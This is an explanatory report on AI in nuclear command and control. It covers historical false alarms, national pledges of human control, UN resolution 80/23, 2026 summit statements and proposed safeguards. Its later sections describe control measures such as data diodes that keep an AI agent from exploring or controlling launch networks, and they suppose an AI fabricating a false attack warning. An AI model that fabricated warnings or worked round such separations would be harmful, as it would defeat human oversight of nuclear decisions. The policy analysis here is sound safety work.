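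Both forecasts are lower than the 2% average for mistaken launches in the 2013 model, even though they also cover deliberate wars and other countries. Part of the gap may arise because a mistaken launch could kill fewer than 10 million people. The rest seems to arise because forecasters think leaders are much less likely to act on a false alarm than the model assumes. The forecasters have no additional cases to learn from, so their forecasts are informed judgements, not independent measurements.

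The headline forecasts do not isolate the effect of AI. In a commentary for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, RAND researchers described six ways AI could cause a major war but judged that it probably would not. They gave no percentage, so their judgment is not directly comparable with the forecasts.

### What near misses can show

Researchers disagree about whether past false alarms are evidence of danger or of safety. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) suggests that a global nuclear war might already have happened if not for people such as Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet officer credited with opposing the use of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On this view, the world was lucky, and a computer in Petrov's place would have followed the protocol.

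Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compares two theories of hazardous organisations. According to the first, they can become highly reliable through backups, training and learning from mistakes. According to the second, small faults in complex, fast-moving systems will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan came to favour the second theory because he found more serious incidents in American nuclear records than he had expected.

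He also found that safety measures could create new dangers. In the 1960s the United States kept a nuclear-armed bomber near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the radar and looked just like an attack on the base.

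Todd La Porte, a leading researcher on reliable organisations, replied in 1994 that Sagan had set up a straw man, because researchers in the field had never claimed that good organisations could prevent every accident. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that most alleged close calls were not very close, since procedures worked and leaders were cautious. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 partly support his argument, because officers rejected them within minutes.

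The fault tree helps explain why the same incidents can support both views. Each incident raises the estimated rate of false alarms, but because none led to war, it also lowers the estimated chance that a false alarm will lead to war. If historians found that there had been twice as many false alarms, the estimated rate would double and the estimated chance of war per alarm would roughly halve, leaving the estimated risk of war about the same.

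Asking what kept each false alarm from escalating, and whether that safeguard would work again, is more useful than counting them. In November 1979, for example, data directly from the sensors showed that a reported attack was false. That check would be weaker if a single AI model processed the data before officers saw them.

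## Human control requirements for nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly pledged to keep nuclear weapons under human control. None of these pledges is a treaty. Some cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information a leader receives beforehand and the steps crews take afterwards.

### What each pledge covers

The United States, Britain and France made one of the broadest pledges in August 2022, in a paper for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised that people would control and take part in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed only the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

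The Arms Control Association has collected these and later statements. The last three columns of the table show which stages each one covers.

| Statement | Key wording | Informing | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions | Critical actions | Yes | Critical actions |
| US and China, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
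| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Not stated | Assumed | Yes |
| China, 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
| India, 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| US report to the 2026 NPT review | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
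| Russian report to the 2026 NPT review | Human judgement has "a decisive role" | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Pakistan, in a reply to the UN | "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

Suppose software merges data from several sensors and wrongly reports that 200 missiles are heading for the United States. If the president then orders a launch, a human has made the decision, and the United States has kept to its 2024 statement with China. The 2022 wording would also have required human control over the process that produced the warning.

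Even the 2022 wording is hard to apply, because the three governments did not list the critical actions or say how much human involvement is enough. An officer who glances at the software's output before passing it on might count as involved. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who in March 2026 called AI "integral" to the command's mission and said it helped to interpret vast amounts of data. This use of AI may be compatible with the American pledge, but outsiders cannot tell how officers check the results.

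In its report to the 2026 review, the United States promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The earlier wording covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. The change may only be meant to shorten the text, but one person anywhere in the flow of information could arguably satisfy the new wording.

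In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch, and that AI is more dangerous because it can fuel arms races, miscalculation and fighting at machine speed. If so, pledges that cover only the launch decision forbid something no government intends to do. These pledges may also fail to rule out a dead hand, a system that retaliates automatically. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for such a system, the president would choose the responses in advance, so a government could claim that a human had made the decision even though software later judged that an attack was under way. Section 1638 is harder to get around in this way because it calls for human action when the order is carried out.

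In the unofficial translation of its statement, Russia promises human involvement and strict oversight by the highest leaders but doesn't specify which tasks people must do. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", as Su and colleagues report in their study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). That leaves open what Russia might do if the technology improves. Russia also opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define it. Pakistan uses that phrase and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle, so even agreeing on wording could be difficult.

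The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. Israel does not openly acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so a public promise about controlling them would be awkward. In October 2025 Su and colleagues also counted Russia and India among the states without a clear position, so the number of pledges has since grown.

Some states without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control itself. Their officials said privately that promising human control might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues say this concern led the United States to leave the promise out of a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought wider support.

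### The UN vote

The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23 of December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, went further than most of the national pledges. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming this and stating that such systems would not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. It also invited them to explain how they would carry out these policies.

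The UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution to keep human control of nuclear weapon systems. Mexico and other countries had proposed it in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). Mennesson and Harjani point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained.

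The United States voted against resolution 80/23, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation gave its clearest reason when it opposed a separate resolution on military AI, which it said could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The separate resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel and North Korea also voting against it, according to the United Nations. The Russian news site Pravda.Ru reports that nuclear states objected to vague language in resolution 80/23 that could restrict military development, but does not name the states.

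The states that rejected the resolution had made similar promises, but the resolution demands more. It applies to the whole command system, whereas the 2022 pledge applies only to critical actions, and it asks governments to publish doctrine that they normally keep secret. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, so the votes suggest that nuclear states want to decide for themselves what human control means. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next annual session.

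### The 2026 treaty review and the US–China talks

The 2026 NPT review drew statements on human control from individual governments, but there is no sign that it produced a shared rule on AI. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association still found no agreed limits on AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to enforce human control. Pravda.Ru later cited the association as saying that the five recognised nuclear powers were holding closed consultations on AI risks as part of the review process. Such talks could let officials discuss systems they would not describe in public, but other countries could not judge the results.

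China and the United States made more visible progress on AI in general than on its nuclear uses. In September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. President Trump said at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

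On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

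Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The two governments described the result differently. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He added that SI should not be autonomous for major military actions, which Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) also reports. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's account and that of China's state news agency, Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

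Neither version mentions nuclear weapons. Bessent's covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement, but it is weaker on human control because it refers to decisions that AI makes with humans "involved", whereas Biden and Xi wanted humans to control the decision. It also leaves "major" undefined. Bessent gave it in a television interview, so it is less authoritative than a joint text.

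President Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way summit the same day. Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, had reported that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control over nuclear use. But the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) doesn't mention AI. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the three governments published versions that differed mainly in the order of names, so the omission was not unique to the Chinese text.

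The new dialogue could cover AI, but the leaders set no timetable for it. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports.

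### Turning the principle into a numerical limit

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Proposals for such safeguards range from calculating the risk to physically separating computers.

Saltini and Pan borrow their idea of a maximum permitted risk from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once prescribed safety features without working out how likely each accident was. By 1986 they had also set a goal that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. A plant could meet such a goal in different ways. The regulator compares this to a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

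For nuclear command, each state would list the events that could start an accidental launch and estimate the chance that every safeguard would fail after each one. The total is:

Risk per year = sum over all starting events of (events per year × chance that every safeguard fails)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system fabricates a serious threat once in ten years. Backup software fails to correct it one time in 100, officers fail to check the source data one time in 100, and leaders act on the false report one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the risk is:

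0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million a year

This event alone would reach the risk limit that Saltini and Pan suggest as an example. If time pressure made officers miss the error one time in ten, the risk would be ten times the limit. The state would then have to remove the AI from that task or strengthen the other safeguards.

A numerical limit would be difficult to verify because the estimates would reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Two states could compare their methods and lists of starting events but would have to trust each other's figures. Saltini and Pan point out that rules about particular kinds of software are also hard to verify, but that does not make a numerical limit any easier to verify.

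The main objection is that the calculation may be meaningless. Shanahan argues that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Reactor engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but almost nobody has experience of a leader responding to a false nuclear warning. A low estimate could also give a government an excuse to install a risky system. The method is probably more useful for comparing two designs than for proving that either is safe enough.

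### Test standards and audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a common test for AI in US nuclear forces. Defence and energy officials would write the test together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's central AI office would apply it, with stricter oversight where an error could lead to escalation. A model that predicts how warheads age would be tested less strictly than one that helps leaders choose a response.

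The tests would measure how often the model invents information, using data close to what it would handle in service, and would include simulated attacks on the software and its operators. Some of the data would be highly secret, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. The proposal would also add two bodies with AI expertise, the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency DARPA, to the council that oversees American nuclear weapons programmes. This would link test results more closely to decisions about what to build.

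Su and colleagues suggest that countries include AI in fail-safe reviews of their nuclear systems, such as the one the United States began in 2022. States that already cooperate could develop a shared test method, as some nuclear states have cooperated on weapon locks. Su and colleagues also propose adapting the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for providers of riskier civilian systems.

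The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by Kimball, also proposes checking compliance through independent audits and regular reports from armed forces on their nuclear uses of AI and the precautions they have taken. An auditor would need access to secret systems, and because the government being audited would control that access, a rival country would have little reason to trust the result.

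Published summaries could still help. A state could disclose which tasks it had tested a system on and what failure rate would make it withdraw the system, without releasing the data. But passing a test would not show how staff would behave when they believed missiles were coming, and Shanahan's objection applies here too. Strategic Command would also have a conflict of interest in judging tools it wants to use.

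### Separating AI from launch systems

Pravda.Ru describes proposals from unnamed experts to physically separate the networks that run analytical AI from launch systems. Information would reach command centres through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and a human operator would have to handle it. Mechanical systems with two keys would control the final steps. The site is a weak source, but Kimball similarly proposes technical "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation.

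A one-way link stops the receiving network from sending anything back. An AI agent on the analytical side could not see how the command network responded, so it would have much more difficulty exploring or controlling that network. But the link must still deliver information, so a false warning could get through as easily as a true one. Having an operator copy the warning by hand would not make it more accurate.

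Inspectors could check hardware more easily than software, since they could see whether a cable was present or examine a one-way device. They would still need access to some of a country's most secret sites, and staff could add a connection after the inspectors left. Inspecting a sample of equipment would also not rule out other routes.

The military objection is that separation would rule out useful tools. American officers want AI to find secure routes for launch orders, which would put it inside the communications network. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could improve safety and efficiency in tasks such as planning and predicting maintenance, provided humans keep the critical judgements. Maintenance software could run on a separate network, but separation would not make a planning tool safe, because its advice would still shape the president's options.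 The proposal would therefore protect much better against intrusion and unauthorised action by a machine than against false information and bad advice.

### Banning particular weapons and targets

The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends against using AI for automated retaliation and considers fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems highly risky. In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced a bill to prohibit spending on the launch of nuclear weapons by autonomous weapon systems. Su and colleagues also want states to ensure that drones never carry nuclear weapons or attack nuclear infrastructure.

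An observer might see a new type of drone but could not easily tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead, or might see a damaged radar but could not easily tell whether software had picked it as a target. A ban on attacking the radar at all would be easier to check than a ban on letting AI choose it as a target. But states may be unwilling to give up targets they consider useful. Ukraine, for example, attacked bombers that Russia was using to launch conventional missiles at it, even though the bombers also had a nuclear role.

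Su and colleagues consider complete bans unlikely because states want military advantages. They instead suggest rules on dangerous behaviour, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. These rules could set procedures for AI-enabled operations that might provoke a rival.

### Limits on AI in early warning

A ban on all AI in early warning would probably come too late, because simple forms are already in use. A narrower rule could let AI help detect a launch but forbid officers from counting its conclusion as independent confirmation. They would have to confirm an attack using data that came from a second kind of sensor and had not been processed by the same software.

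A requirement to check warning data would address false information more directly than a promise that a human will make the final decision. A state could verify its own compliance by tracing the data during exercises, but other states would see at most the written procedure. The main objection is that the delay could leave too little time to launch under attack. The check might also reject a correct warning.

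Su and colleagues think concern about AI input to launch-under-attack decisions could create an opportunity for agreement. Kimball proposes that nuclear states move away from plans for a prompt counterattack altogether, which would give leaders more time to discover an error, whether it came from AI or older equipment.

Inspectors could partly verify a change to these plans if it involved physical steps, such as storing warheads away from missiles, but they would have no way to check a mere promise to wait. Military planners would object that an enemy might destroy land-based missiles before they could be launched, though this risk is less serious for a country whose submarines would likely survive an attack. States do not seem ready to accept that risk. Su and colleagues find that countries with plans to launch before enemy warheads land appear to be growing more committed to them, and American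 officials have claimed that China may be developing such plans too.
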